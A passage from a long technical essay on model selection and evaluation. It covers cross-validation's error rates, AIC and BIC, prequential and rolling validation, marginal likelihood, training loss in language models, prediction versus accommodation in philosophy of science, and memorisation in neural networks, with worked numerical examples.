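B therefore wins if b has the same sign as a and is more than half as large. Let r be the number of held-out cases divided by the number of training cases. Rescaling a and b to have variance 1 turns this condition into a pair of opposite wedges in the plane, and the probability that B wins is the share of the full circle that they cover:

P(B wins) = arctan(2/√r)/π

This formula does not depend on the sample size, so with 80% of the data used for training, the worse model is chosen 42% of the time whether there are a hundred cases or a hundred million.

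Cross-validation does better than one split because it averages over several. With K folds, it picks B if the K fold averages are far enough from zero that their t-statistic satisfies t² > (2K − 1)/(K − 1). The probability of picking B again depends only on K, except in leave-one-out, where K grows with n and the probability approaches about 16%.

| Method | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| One split, 80% for training | 42% |
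| One split, 50% for training | 35% |
| One split, 1% for training | 6% |
| Five-fold | 21% |
| Ten-fold | 18% |
| Leave-one-out, large sample | 16% |

This also explains the error rate Rivals and Personnaz found for leave-one-out on data without a trend, because their straight line, like B, has one unnecessary parameter.

More data doesn't help, because doubling the whole dataset halves both B's excess error and the noise in the comparison. The excess error is about 1 divided by the number of training cases, and the noise is about 2 divided by the square root of the product of the training and held-out sample sizes.

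### When more data does help

Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, turned this reasoning into a general condition, which Lei restates in a stronger form for K-fold cross-validation with a fixed number of folds. It concerns two regression procedures and squared loss. Let Ψ be the worse procedure's excess error when it trains on the data outside one fold. Suppose that the better procedure's excess error is smaller by at least a constant proportion, that the prediction errors are bounded apart from noise, and that the training set keeps growing. The probability of choosing the better procedure then goes to one if

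(number of held-out cases) × Ψ → ∞

The gap between the two procedures is of order Ψ, and the noise in comparing their held-out losses is of order √(Ψ/n_held-out). The ratio of the gap to the noise is therefore of order √(n_held-out · Ψ), which grows exactly when n_held-out · Ψ grows.

In the example of zero and the average, Ψ is about 1/n_training and the product is about r. The product grows only if the held-out part becomes overwhelmingly larger than the training part, which does not happen in any ordinary K-fold split. The same is true whenever both candidates are correct models with a fixed number of parameters.

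If the worse candidate is wrong, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, Ψ settles at a constant, and any held-out set that keeps growing is enough to detect the difference. Flexible methods such as smoothing splines fall in between, with excess error that shrinks more slowly than 1/n. Ordinary five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation is consistent for these, but improvement can be slow. When estimating a smooth curve, the excess error typically shrinks as n^(−0.8), so n times the excess error grows as n^0.2, and doubling that product takes 32 times as much data. *Cross Validation for Comparing Multiple Density Estimation Procedures* (Lian, 2007) extends the consistency result to choosing among estimates of a probability distribution.

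Yang's simulations agree with the theory. They used cross-validation to choose among a straight line, a quadratic and a smoothing spline fitted to noisy data. When the true function was a straight line, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 with the split ratio fixed did not lead cross-validation to choose the line more often. When the true function had a slight quadratic curve, cross-validation chose correctly more often with more data. When it had a sharp bump, which only the spline could follow, cross-validation rarely chose wrongly, even with 90% of the data used for training. Averaging the losses over 100 random splits worked best overall, and a single split was clearly worse.

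Averaging over splits doesn't make an inconsistent split ratio consistent, however. Yang proves this with the same comparison between predicting zero and predicting the average, using every possible split at a given ratio. B is then selected if n times the squared sample average, divided by the estimated variance, exceeds 1 + n/n_training. At any fixed ratio this threshold stays the same as n grows, so some probability of error remains.

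### What the mistake costs

Someone who only wants predictions has little reason to worry about the 16% of samples in which leave-one-out errs. If the researcher selects B and refits it to all n cases, its excess error is the square of the sample average, which is 1/n on average over all samples. A selector that sometimes picks A can't have a larger average excess. For leave-one-out, the average is 0.57/n over all samples. It rises to about 3.6/n in the samples where leave-one-out errs, because their averages are furthest from zero. With 1,000 cases, the wrong choice typically raises expected squared error from 1 to about 1.0036.

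### Two penalties and their conflict

Many statisticians select models without holding out any data. They score each model on its training fit and add a penalty for its number of parameters. Let L be the logarithm of the probability that the model, at its best-fitting parameter values, assigns to the data, and let d be its number of parameters. The two standard criteria, both to be minimised, are

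AIC = −2L + 2d

BIC = −2L + d log n

Akaike derived his criterion, AIC, to estimate loss on new data. Its penalty corrects for the fact that training loss tends to be lower than loss on new data. Schwarz derived BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, to approximate choosing the model that gives the data the highest probability, averaged over the model's possible parameter values.

In the example, with the variance known to be 1, B's fit improves on A's by n times the squared sample average. AIC selects B if this improvement exceeds 2, which is also the leave-one-out threshold in large samples. BIC selects B only if the improvement exceeds log n. With 1,000 cases, log n is 6.9 and BIC selects the wrong model 0.9% of the time, falling to 0.02% with a million cases.

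Averaging over all splits can also behave like BIC. With 1,000 cases, Yang's threshold of 1 + n/n_training equals BIC's threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, if about 17% of the data are used for training. More generally, Stone showed in 1977 that leave-one-out is asymptotically equivalent to AIC under regularity conditions. Shao's work in the 1990s, summarised by Ding and colleagues, extends this to other splits of regression data. Cross-validation behaves like AIC if the held-out part is a vanishing fraction of the training part, and like BIC if the held-out part is overwhelmingly larger.

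BIC seems better in the example only because the true mean is exactly zero. If the true mean is 0.08 and there are 1,000 cases, BIC picks zero in just over half of all samples, and its excess error averages 0.0040. AIC's averages 0.0015, and always using the sample mean would give 0.0010. Whatever the true mean, AIC's average excess error is at most about 1.65/n. BIC's can reach 4.0/n with 1,000 cases and 7.7/n with a million, and this multiple of 1/n keeps growing as n increases.

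Yang proved in 2005 that no rule can be both consistent and safe in the worst case, and the example shows why. A sample with a true mean of c/√n looks much like one with a mean of zero, however large n is. A consistent rule almost never picks B when the mean is zero, so in large enough samples it almost never picks B when the mean is c/√n either. The rule's excess error is then about c²/n, and c can be as large as we like.

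Ding and colleagues call this conflict "unbridgeable" under a worst-case standard. A partial compromise is possible if we instead fix the source of the data and let the sample grow. AIC is then asymptotically efficient when no candidate is exactly true, and BIC is both consistent and efficient when one is. A newer method, the bridge criterion, uses a penalty that grows roughly with the logarithm of d and considers only models no larger than AIC's choice. It behaves like AIC when no candidate is true and like BIC when one is, so the user doesn't have to know which situation applies, but it is still subject to Yang's theorem.

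### Preferring the simpler model

Cross-validation tends to choose models that are slightly too complex, and researchers have proposed several corrections. The most common is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best score. Lei classes such rules as heuristic adjustments.

When the choice is between predicting zero (A) and predicting the average (B), the rule prevents nearly every wrong choice of B, but it also keeps A too often when B is better. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of a squared-error score is about 0.045, and B has to beat A by more than that. If the true mean is 0.2, A's excess error is 0.04 and B's is 0.001, yet the rule keeps A about 70% of the time, whereas BIC would almost always choose B.

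The rule is so cautious here because it uses the standard error of one model's score, when it should use the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Both models use the same draws, so most of the noise in A's score is also in B's and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The standard error of the difference is about 0.013 when the sample average is 0.2. A rule that required B to win by one of these standard errors would wrongly choose B 0.6% of the time when the true mean is zero, and would almost always choose it when the mean is 0.2. Bates and colleagues also found that the usual standard error can be much too small when there are few cases and many variables. The one-standard-error margin is therefore a convention with no fixed error rate, and how strict it is depends on how similar the candidates are.

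Model confidence sets work directly with the differences in error between candidates, and list every candidate whose expected error is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. If the data can't distinguish the candidates, the list is long. A researcher who wants a single model can take the simplest one on the list. In our example with one 80/20 split, dropping A only if its held-out loss is significantly higher than B's at the one-sided 5% level reduces the probability of wrongly choosing B from 42% to about 3%.

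Lei reports that choosing the simplest model in a cross-validated confidence set can be consistent in classical problems where K-fold cross-validation is not, such as choosing the variables in a linear regression. At a fixed confidence level some probability of error always remains, so consistency requires the level to rise towards 100% as the sample grows. Yang's 2005 theorem then applies here as well, and the method will sometimes discard a small but real effect that would have improved predictions. That makes it a good choice for a scientist looking for the variables that matter, and a doubtful one for someone who only wants low expected error. (A variant of cross-validation for data that arrive in sequence, rolling validation, can be consistent without any such correction, even though it resembles leave-one-out.)

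If prediction is the only aim, there may be no need to choose one candidate. Yang warns that forcing a choice between candidates that are hard to distinguish can substantially harm accuracy, and suggests averaging their predictions instead. In the earlier example with ten draws and a true mean of 0.5, predicting halfway between zero and the sample average (c = 0.5) has a lower expected error than either candidate.

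## Scoring each prediction before the answer is seen

In cross-validation, any two cases in different folds help predict each other, so the losses are not independent. Taking the cases in sequence avoids this. The system predicts the first case, we score the prediction, the system learns from the case, and it predicts the next one. Every case serves as held-out data once and as training data from then on.

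Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, built a general approach to statistics on this procedure and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". In his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, he describes the basic idea as judging future predictive performance by past predictive performance. The main rule, "no peeping", is that each forecast must be made before its outcome is observed.

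*Prequential Analysis*, a NeurIPS tutorial, recommends sequential scoring even for data with no natural order, because it never uses two cases to forecast each other. When the majority-label rule is applied to 100 fair coin flips, the sequential estimate of its error is typically off by 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for leave-one-out, because each flip is independent of the flips before it.

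The total includes the errors of early models trained on little data, so it can overstate the final model's error. Suppose we predict each of 1,000 standard normal draws with the average of the draws before it. The excess squared error averages 0.0075 over the sequence, while the average of all 1,000 draws has an expected excess of only 0.001. Sequential scores are therefore better for comparing procedures than for estimating how well the final model will do.

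### Ten tosses of a coin

When predictions are probabilities, the usual score is logarithmic. A model that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the loss is 1 bit when p is one half and 2 bits when p is one quarter.

A fair-coin model always gives heads a probability of one half and pays 10 bits for ten tosses. A second model learns the coin's bias. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after h heads in i tosses it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(i + 2). These are its costs for one sequence with seven heads:

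| Toss | Outcome | Probability given to it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Heads | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Tails | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 4 | Heads | 3/5 | 0.74 |
| 5 | Heads | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | Heads | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | Tails | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 8 | Heads | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 9 | Tails | 3/10 | 1.74 |
| 10 | Heads | 7/11 | 0.65 |

The ten probabilities multiply to 1/1,320, so the total is 10.4 bits. Any other order of seven heads and three tails gives the same product.

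We could also look at all ten tosses first and then choose the bias that fits them best, which is 0.7. The total loss is then 8.8 bits, but this is a training loss, because we chose the bias using the same tosses that we score.

| Heads in 10 tosses | Fair coin | Learning model | Best bias, fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
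| 9 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The fitted bias never has a higher training loss than the fair coin, so we can't use training loss to tell when the coin is probably fair. The fair coin gets the better sequential score at seven heads in ten flips, and the learning model does at eight. Favouring the fair coin at seven is reasonable, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 34% of the time.

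Scoring each prediction before the toss is seen penalises the learning model's extra parameter without an explicit penalty term, because the model has to predict using an inexact estimate of the bias. After i tosses, this inexactness adds about 1/(2i) on average to the log loss of the next prediction, measured in natural logarithms. Over n tosses, the added loss totals about ½ log n, which grows at the same rate as BIC's penalty.

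Despite this penalty, a flexible model can predict better overall if there is something to learn. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the total loss is 1,000 bits for the fair-coin model and 886 for the learning model, which is 5 more than for the best bias fitted afterwards. With 500 heads, the learning model's loss is 1,005 bits, 5 more than the fair-coin model's. Dawid writes that both underfitting and overfitting are "automatically and appropriately penalized".

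### The chain rule and code length

For a Bayesian model, we can get the total sequential score without making any of the predictions one at a time. Suppose that, at parameter value θ, the model treats cases as independent with probability f_θ(y), and let π(θ) be its prior. The marginal likelihood of the first i cases is their probability averaged over the prior:

mᵢ = ∫ f_θ(y₁) ⋯ f_θ(yᵢ) π(θ) dθ

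After i − 1 cases, Bayes' rule gives the posterior f_θ(y₁) ⋯ f_θ(yᵢ₋₁) π(θ)/mᵢ₋₁. The model predicts the next case by averaging f_θ(yᵢ) over this posterior, which gives

p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = mᵢ/mᵢ₋₁

Multiplying these ratios from the first case to the last cancels everything except mₙ, because m₀ = 1. Taking logarithms gives

−log mₙ = Σ −log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The left side looks like a measure of fit to the whole dataset, but it equals the sum of held-out losses on the right. In the coin example, the marginal likelihood is 1/1,320, and its negative logarithm is 10.4 bits. Dawid points out that likelihood, read as this sum, is useful even if none of the models is true.

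The same number is the length of a message. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, developed from the late 1970s, is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Coding theory provides codes that use about −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p. If a sender and a receiver both run the learning model, the receiver can decode the first toss, update the model, and use the new probabilities to decode the second. The whole message takes about 10.4 bits.

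A receiver who doesn't know that the bias is 0.7 can't decode the 8.8-bit description. The sender could first transmit the number of heads, which has 11 possible values and takes log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits, and then say which of the 120 possible orders occurred, which takes 6.9 bits. The total is again 10.4 bits.

### Early predictions count as much as late ones

The marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so we can average the sequential score over all orders. The i-th term then becomes the average log probability of a randomly chosen case after training on i − 1 random others. This is the average score per held-out case in cross-validation that leaves out n − i + 1 cases. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves that the log marginal likelihood therefore equals the sum of these leave-p-out scores for every p from 1 to n.

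The sum includes p = n, where the model has no training data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to use validation sets as large as the whole dataset. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. These terms depend heavily on the prior and can determine the result.

In one of their examples, the data are 100 points scattered around a straight line with slope 0.5. The candidate models are a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a moderate prior on the coefficients (variance 1), the marginal likelihood correctly favours the line. With a vague prior (variance 10,000), it favours the constant, whose log marginal likelihood is −158.8 against −160.8 for the line. If the models first train on 10% of the data and only the later predictions count, the line scores highest under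 every prior they tried.

The choice between predicting zero and predicting the average shows where the error comes from. Suppose 100 draws with variance 1 have an average of 0.3, which is also the true mean. One model fixes the mean at zero. The other has a normal prior for the mean, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. After training, the second model has almost no excess squared error, while the first has 0.09. But the marginal likelihood favours the first by a factor of 11. The vague prior spreads the second model's first prediction, made before training on any draws, over hundreds of units, which lowers its marginal likelihood by a factor of about 100. If that prediction were left out, the second model would score higher for almost any order of the draws.

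Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the marginal likelihood has a more fundamental problem than badly chosen priors. It is the probability that the model would have generated the training data before learning anything from them, whereas someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well it predicts new data. A model that has a diffuse prior but learns quickly can have a poor marginal likelihood and a very good posterior. They report that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation across neural network architectures, and that using it to set hyperparameters can lead to both underfitting and overfitting.

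Their partial remedy is a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the predictions made after some training. They find that it tracks generalisation better. They still consider the ordinary version suitable for comparing fixed hypotheses, and it often works better than cross-validation for tuning Gaussian processes, a flexible family of regression models.

### When rolling validation works and leave-one-out doesn't

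Sequential scoring also works with squared error and with procedures that have no prior. Rolling validation, which Zhang and Lei proposed in 2023, adds up each procedure's losses on each successive case before that case is used for training, and chooses the procedure with the smallest total. It starts by training on very few cases and adds one at a time, whereas leave-one-out always trains on n − 1.

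This difference matters in the example where the true mean is zero and the choice is between predicting zero and predicting the average. Leave-one-out still wrongly chooses the average about 16% of the time in large samples, because the average's total expected disadvantage stays near 1 as n grows. In rolling validation, the average's expected disadvantages on successive draws are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows like log n while the noise stays roughly constant. By direct calculation, rolling validation wrongly chooses the average about 0.7% of the time with 1,000 draws, close to BIC's 0.9%. Yang's theorem still applies, so rolling validation will sometimes miss small real effects.

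Lei gives a general condition under which rolling validation chooses the better of two procedures with probability approaching one. Suppose that both procedures' excess errors shrink like n^(−a), with the better one's error smaller by a constant factor, and that replacing one earlier case changes the prediction made after n cases by about n^(−b). The theorem requires bounded predictions and b > (1 + a)/2. For flexible methods with a = 0.8, b must exceed 0.9. The sample average has a = 1 and b = 1, so it just misses the condition, but the calculation above shows that rolling validation still works in that example.

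Early predictions can also distort the results of rolling validation. Suppose one procedure's error shrinks like n^(−0.8) and another's like n^(−0.5), and the first starts out worse but becomes more accurate after 1,000 cases. Ignoring noise, its total loss stays higher until about 21,000 cases. Weighted rolling validation gives later cases more influence by multiplying the loss on each case by a power of its position in the sequence. With weights proportional to position, which Lei recommends as a rule of thumb, the first procedure's weighted total becomes lower at about 2,100 cases.

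These weights are a poor choice for the example of zero and the average. They make the expected disadvantage and the noise both grow in proportion to n, so the probability of a wrong choice no longer goes to zero.

The main practical advantage of rolling validation is that it doesn't require storing the data. *Estimation and Inference for One-pass Streaming Function-on-Function Regression* (2026) uses the weighted version to tune a method that predicts one curve from another and reads each case only once. In simulations with 500 to 10,000 cases, an estimator with access to the whole dataset had smaller average errors than the one-pass method in every scenario, but the gap narrowed as more cases arrived.

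### The training loss of a language model

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, scores each prediction before learning from the answer. At each step, the program takes a batch of text, uses the current parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and computes the loss. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If the run goes through shuffled text once and no passage occurs twice, every batch is new to the model when it makes its predictions, so the recorded training loss is a held-out score even though nobody set any data aside.

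The loss on each new batch, recorded before the model trains on it, only approximates the final model's expected error. A single batch is noisy, so people usually average the loss over many recent batches, but those losses come from slightly less trained versions of the model. Some training methods also switch off random parts of the network, which makes the recorded loss worse than the full network's loss. If the developers change the mixture of text during the run, the latest losses measure error only on the latest mixture.

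If a model goes through the same text a second time, its score becomes an ordinary training loss, because it has already seen the answers. In the coin example, the learning model gives heads a probability of 2/3 after seven heads in ten tosses. Its loss with this prediction is 8.8 bits on the same ten tosses, but would average 10.8 bits on ten new tosses of a fair coin. The difference is modest because the model has only one parameter. It may be much larger for a network that can store whole passages.

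Duplicated text has the same effect within a single pass, because the second copy of an article is no longer new. If a tenth of the tokens in each batch belong to passages the model has already seen, and its loss is 1 bit per token on those and 3 bits on new text, the recorded loss is 2.8 bits, which understates its loss on new text. Some repetition is legitimate. Standard licences and legal notices recur in the text a model will process in use, so a low loss on them is part of its real performance. But copies that exist only because a web crawler saved the same page many times are a form of leakage and make the score misleading.

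### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about a similar question, whether data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when someone built the theory to fit them (accommodation). Predictivists hold that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later suggested that prediction seems special only because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it.

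The most extreme version of predictivism, that data never support a theory built to fit them, is hard to defend. In Colin Howson's counterexample, an urn holds an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in the sample. The data clearly support this hypothesis, even though the person used them to form it.

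Patrick Maher gives an example in favour of prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses that look random, then recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher argues that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results is no evidence of one.

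Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the methods used to fit the data fail to guard against overfitting. A theory built without the data can't have overfitted them. On this view, a successful prediction is useful mainly as a sign of how the theorist worked, and accommodating the data is not a defect if the theorist uses a suitable penalty or cross-validation.

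This explains Howson's urn well, since fitting one proportion to many draws leaves little room for overfitting. It also explains why the advantage of prediction nearly disappears in Marc Lange's variation of Maher's example, where the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. One short rule fits that pattern, while fitting an arbitrary sequence takes a separate choice for each toss.

The chain rule also supports Hitchcock and Sober. If a model's prior is fixed independently of the data, its total score is the same whether the data arrived before or after someone wrote the model down. But a theorist who sees seven heads and then proposes a model certain that the bias is 0.7 gets a score of 8.8 bits, and the calculation doesn't show that the model was chosen to fit the data. A prediction made in advance rules this out without anyone having to inspect the theorist's reasoning.

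The claim that only overfitting matters seems too strong when we don't know how a theory came about. The person who called 99 tosses correctly has shown more than an absence of overfitting, because someone guessing at random wouldn't have overfitted either. Roger White argues that even fully informed scientists can't be certain how reliable their own methods are, so they still learn something from a successful prediction. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that accommodation has an advantage too. Hitchcock and Sober's answer is more convincing for a learning system whose code and data are on record, because we can check directly what the system fitted and how it guarded against overfitting. It is harder to check how the system's designers were influenced by data they had already seen.

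## Whether a good held-out score rules out memorisation

A model can predict new cases well and still get some of its training cases right only because it trained on them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures this for one training case at a time, by comparing models trained with that case and without it:

mem(i) = P(right on case i after training on all n cases) − P(right on case i after training on the other n − 1)

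The probabilities account for the randomness in training, such as a network's random starting parameters. If 98% of models trained with a photograph label it correctly, and only 20% of those trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.78. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

A training error of zero doesn't imply memorisation in this sense. A network that has learned to add gets every sum in its training set right, but it would have got each one right even if that sum had been left out of training, so every sum has a memorisation score of zero.

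Overfitting is also different, although the two are linked. For any single case, the probability of an error after training on everything equals the probability of an error after training on the other cases, minus mem(i). Averaging over the cases and over possible training sets gives

average memorisation = expected error (with n − 1 training cases) − training error

The right-hand side is the gap between expected error and training error. Memorising a label widens this gap but, unlike overfitting, may not make predictions on new cases worse.

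A good held-out score limits the memorisation of labels, because training error can't be negative and so average memorisation can't exceed expected error. If expected error is 5%, average memorisation is at most 0.05, but the model could still have fully memorised one label in twenty. The limit covers only labels, and a model may store much else about its training data.

For language models, "memorisation" usually means verbatim recall. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) counts a passage as extracted if the model, given the words that come before it, generates it exactly. A model might do this for a passage it has never seen, if the passage is predictable enough. And an image classifier may have memorised a label without being able to reproduce any part of the image.

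### Three ways to store the training data

The simplest memoriser is a lookup table that returns the stored label for any training input and guesses on all others. With ten equally common classes, its training error is zero, its held-out error is 90% and its average memorisation is 0.9. Any candidate that has learned something useful will have a lower held-out error.

The nearest-neighbour rule also stores every training case, but it gives a new case the label of the most similar stored one. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, worked out how well it does with unlimited data. Suppose there are two classes, and at a given point the less likely label has probability r. No rule can have an error below r there. As the sample grows, the nearest stored case gets so close that its label is effectively another draw with the same probabilities. The rule errs when the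 two draws differ, which has probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all points, and writing R for the lowest possible error overall, the limiting error is at most

2R(1 − R)

If R is 10%, the nearest-neighbour rule's limiting error is at most 18%. The error is lower if the uncertainty is concentrated in some of the cases. For example, when a fifth of cases are coin flips and the rest are certain, R is still 10% and the limiting error is also 10%.

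But a rule can store every training case while barely memorising their labels. With the nearest-neighbour rule, a training case has a memorisation score of 1 if its closest neighbour has the other label, and 0 if the labels agree. When the less likely label has probability 10% everywhere, the average score is 0.18. If the five nearest cases vote instead, with a training case counting as its own nearest neighbour, the rule stores just as much data, but average memorisation falls below 0.01 and the limiting error falls from 18% to 10.7%. Memorisation makes predictions worse here, so selecting the number of neighbours on held-out data would remove nearly all of it.

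Memorisation can also leave the held-out score unchanged. Feldman points out that any learner can be made to fit its training cases, or to miss them, with practically no effect on its error elsewhere. Suppose a photograph classifier has 10% error on both training and new pictures, so its average memorisation is zero. A second system stores the training pictures and their labels in a table, and uses the classifier only when a picture isn't in the table. New photographs almost never match a stored one pixel for pixel, so held-out error stays at 10%, while training error drops to zero and average memorisation rises to 0.10. The two systems can't be distinguished by any amount of held-out data, so good prediction doesn't rule out memorisation.

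### Networks that fit random labels

The modern debate about memorisation began with the random-label experiment described earlier, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained several standard image networks on random labels, with the same settings as for true labels. On CIFAR-10, all of them reached or nearly reached 100% training accuracy, and training took only a modest factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and error on new pictures rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew.

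*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a problem for the classical theory. Networks that generalise well can also fit randomly labelled training data almost perfectly. A learner limited to simple functions would do badly on such data, so we can't explain the networks' good generalisation by supposing that, despite their many parameters, they can in effect represent only simple functions.

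The usual safeguards against overfitting don't resolve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that networks often generalised reasonably well without these safeguards, and that an ImageNet network could fit about 90% of random labels even with them. One exception was AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to fit random labels when training penalised large parameters.

The experiment shows what networks are able to memorise. To estimate how much they memorise with true labels, we can use the gap between training and held-out accuracy. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the best version of three networks, and for one trained on random labels:

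| Network | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Average memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 89.3% | 0.11 |
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 81.2% | 0.19 |
| Fully connected, three layers | 100% | 53.4% | 0.47 |
| Inception, random labels | 100% | 9.8% | 0.90 |

Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, average memorisation equals expected error, so the network with the best held-out score also memorises least. This is the case where the common intuition about held-out testing is correct.

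A good held-out score does not rule out memorisation when some candidates fit the training data less closely than others. Differential privacy, for example, is a mathematical limit on how much any one training case can affect the resulting model. Feldman notes that training under a strict version of it leaves very little gap between training and test error, so the models memorise few labels. But he also cites a 2017 comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. Selecting by held-out score would therefore favour the models trained without privacy, which memorise more.

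### Why rare cases make memorisation useful

Feldman's explanation is that many kinds of case are rare. A collection of bird photographs contains thousands of combinations of species, pose, distance and lighting, and many of them appear only once. If the learner can't work out the label of such a picture from the others, it can fit the picture only by memorising the label. This helps if similar pictures turn up later.

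Whether more pictures of a given kind will turn up depends on how common that kind is. With n training cases, a kind that makes up about 1/n of all cases will often appear once in training, and will keep appearing when the system is in use. A much rarer kind might also appear once, by chance, and memorising it is nearly useless. The learner sees one example either way and can't tell which kind it has, so it has to memorise the useless examples to benefit from the useful ones.

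In Feldman's basic model, the learner doesn't know how common each kind is, only the general pattern of frequencies. Let τ be the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in training. Then for every learner

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen cases it gets wrong)

The result follows because a learner that mislabels a kind it has seen only once will repeat the mistake whenever that kind comes up again, which happens with frequency τ on average.

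In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training cases, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training cases are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses the labels of all these cases from ten classes loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9), which is large compared with the best possible error of about 15%.

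The argument extends to some wrong labels. If a picture is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is to memorise the label, even though some of these labels will be wrong. But if a mislabelled picture is of a common kind, the other pictures of that kind reveal the error, and memorising the wrong label may do harm.

Real photographs never repeat exactly, so the theory needs the further assumption that fitting a training case changes the predictions on similar new cases. The classifier with a table of stored pictures lacks this property, so its memorisation does not help it classify new pictures. The nearest-neighbour rule has the property when cases of the same kind lie close together. Feldman proves that certain linear classifiers also have it, given enough input variables, and argues that neural networks probably do.

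### What happens when memorised cases are removed

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (the 100-class version of CIFAR), giving each network a random 70% of the training pictures. Every picture was in the training set for some networks and absent for others, so they could estimate all the memorisation scores from the same runs. Measuring the scores directly would have taken millions of runs, because they would have had to retrain a network many times without each picture.

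On ImageNet, about 32% of training pictures had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6 points. The high-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual examples and mislabelled or ambiguous ones, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training picture substantially raised accuracy on one test picture. They found 1,641 pairs on ImageNet and 1,015 on CIFAR-100, and most of the test pictures in these pairs depended on a single training picture. They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in the pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss was on the test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

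This second result probably overstates how much those particular pictures help in general. The researchers chose them because they had a close match in this test set, and a fresh test set would contain fewer matches for them. Some of the matches also reflect leakage, since the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker and usually showed different but similar-looking scenes. The ImageNet comparison avoids this selection problem because memorisation scores don't depend on the test set. It is therefore better evidence that memorised labels are worth keeping, although the advantage over random pictures was under one point.

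In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that certain safeguards made a network less able to fit random labels but had little effect on its accuracy on true ones, and concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all their networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%, so the networks must have memorised many of those labels. This seems right, since the gap between training and test accuracy alone implies an average memorisation score of about 0.2 or more.

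*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets. Memorising helped only a little on MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising can help with more than close matches to memorised examples, because a model may combine rare things it has memorised.

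### Double descent and benign overfitting

If a model can fit every training case and still predict well, the textbook picture of a single best complexity needs revising. In double descent, expected error falls and then rises as models grow, as the textbook picture predicts, but it peaks where they become just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

This can happen even in linear regression. Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of 1,000 independent standard normal inputs, plus noise with variance 0.1. The squared weights add up to 1, with 0.2 split equally among the first 20 inputs and 0.8 split among the other 980. There are 300 training cases, and each candidate fits a regression using only the first p inputs. When p exceeds 300, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the method takes the set with the smallest sum of squares.

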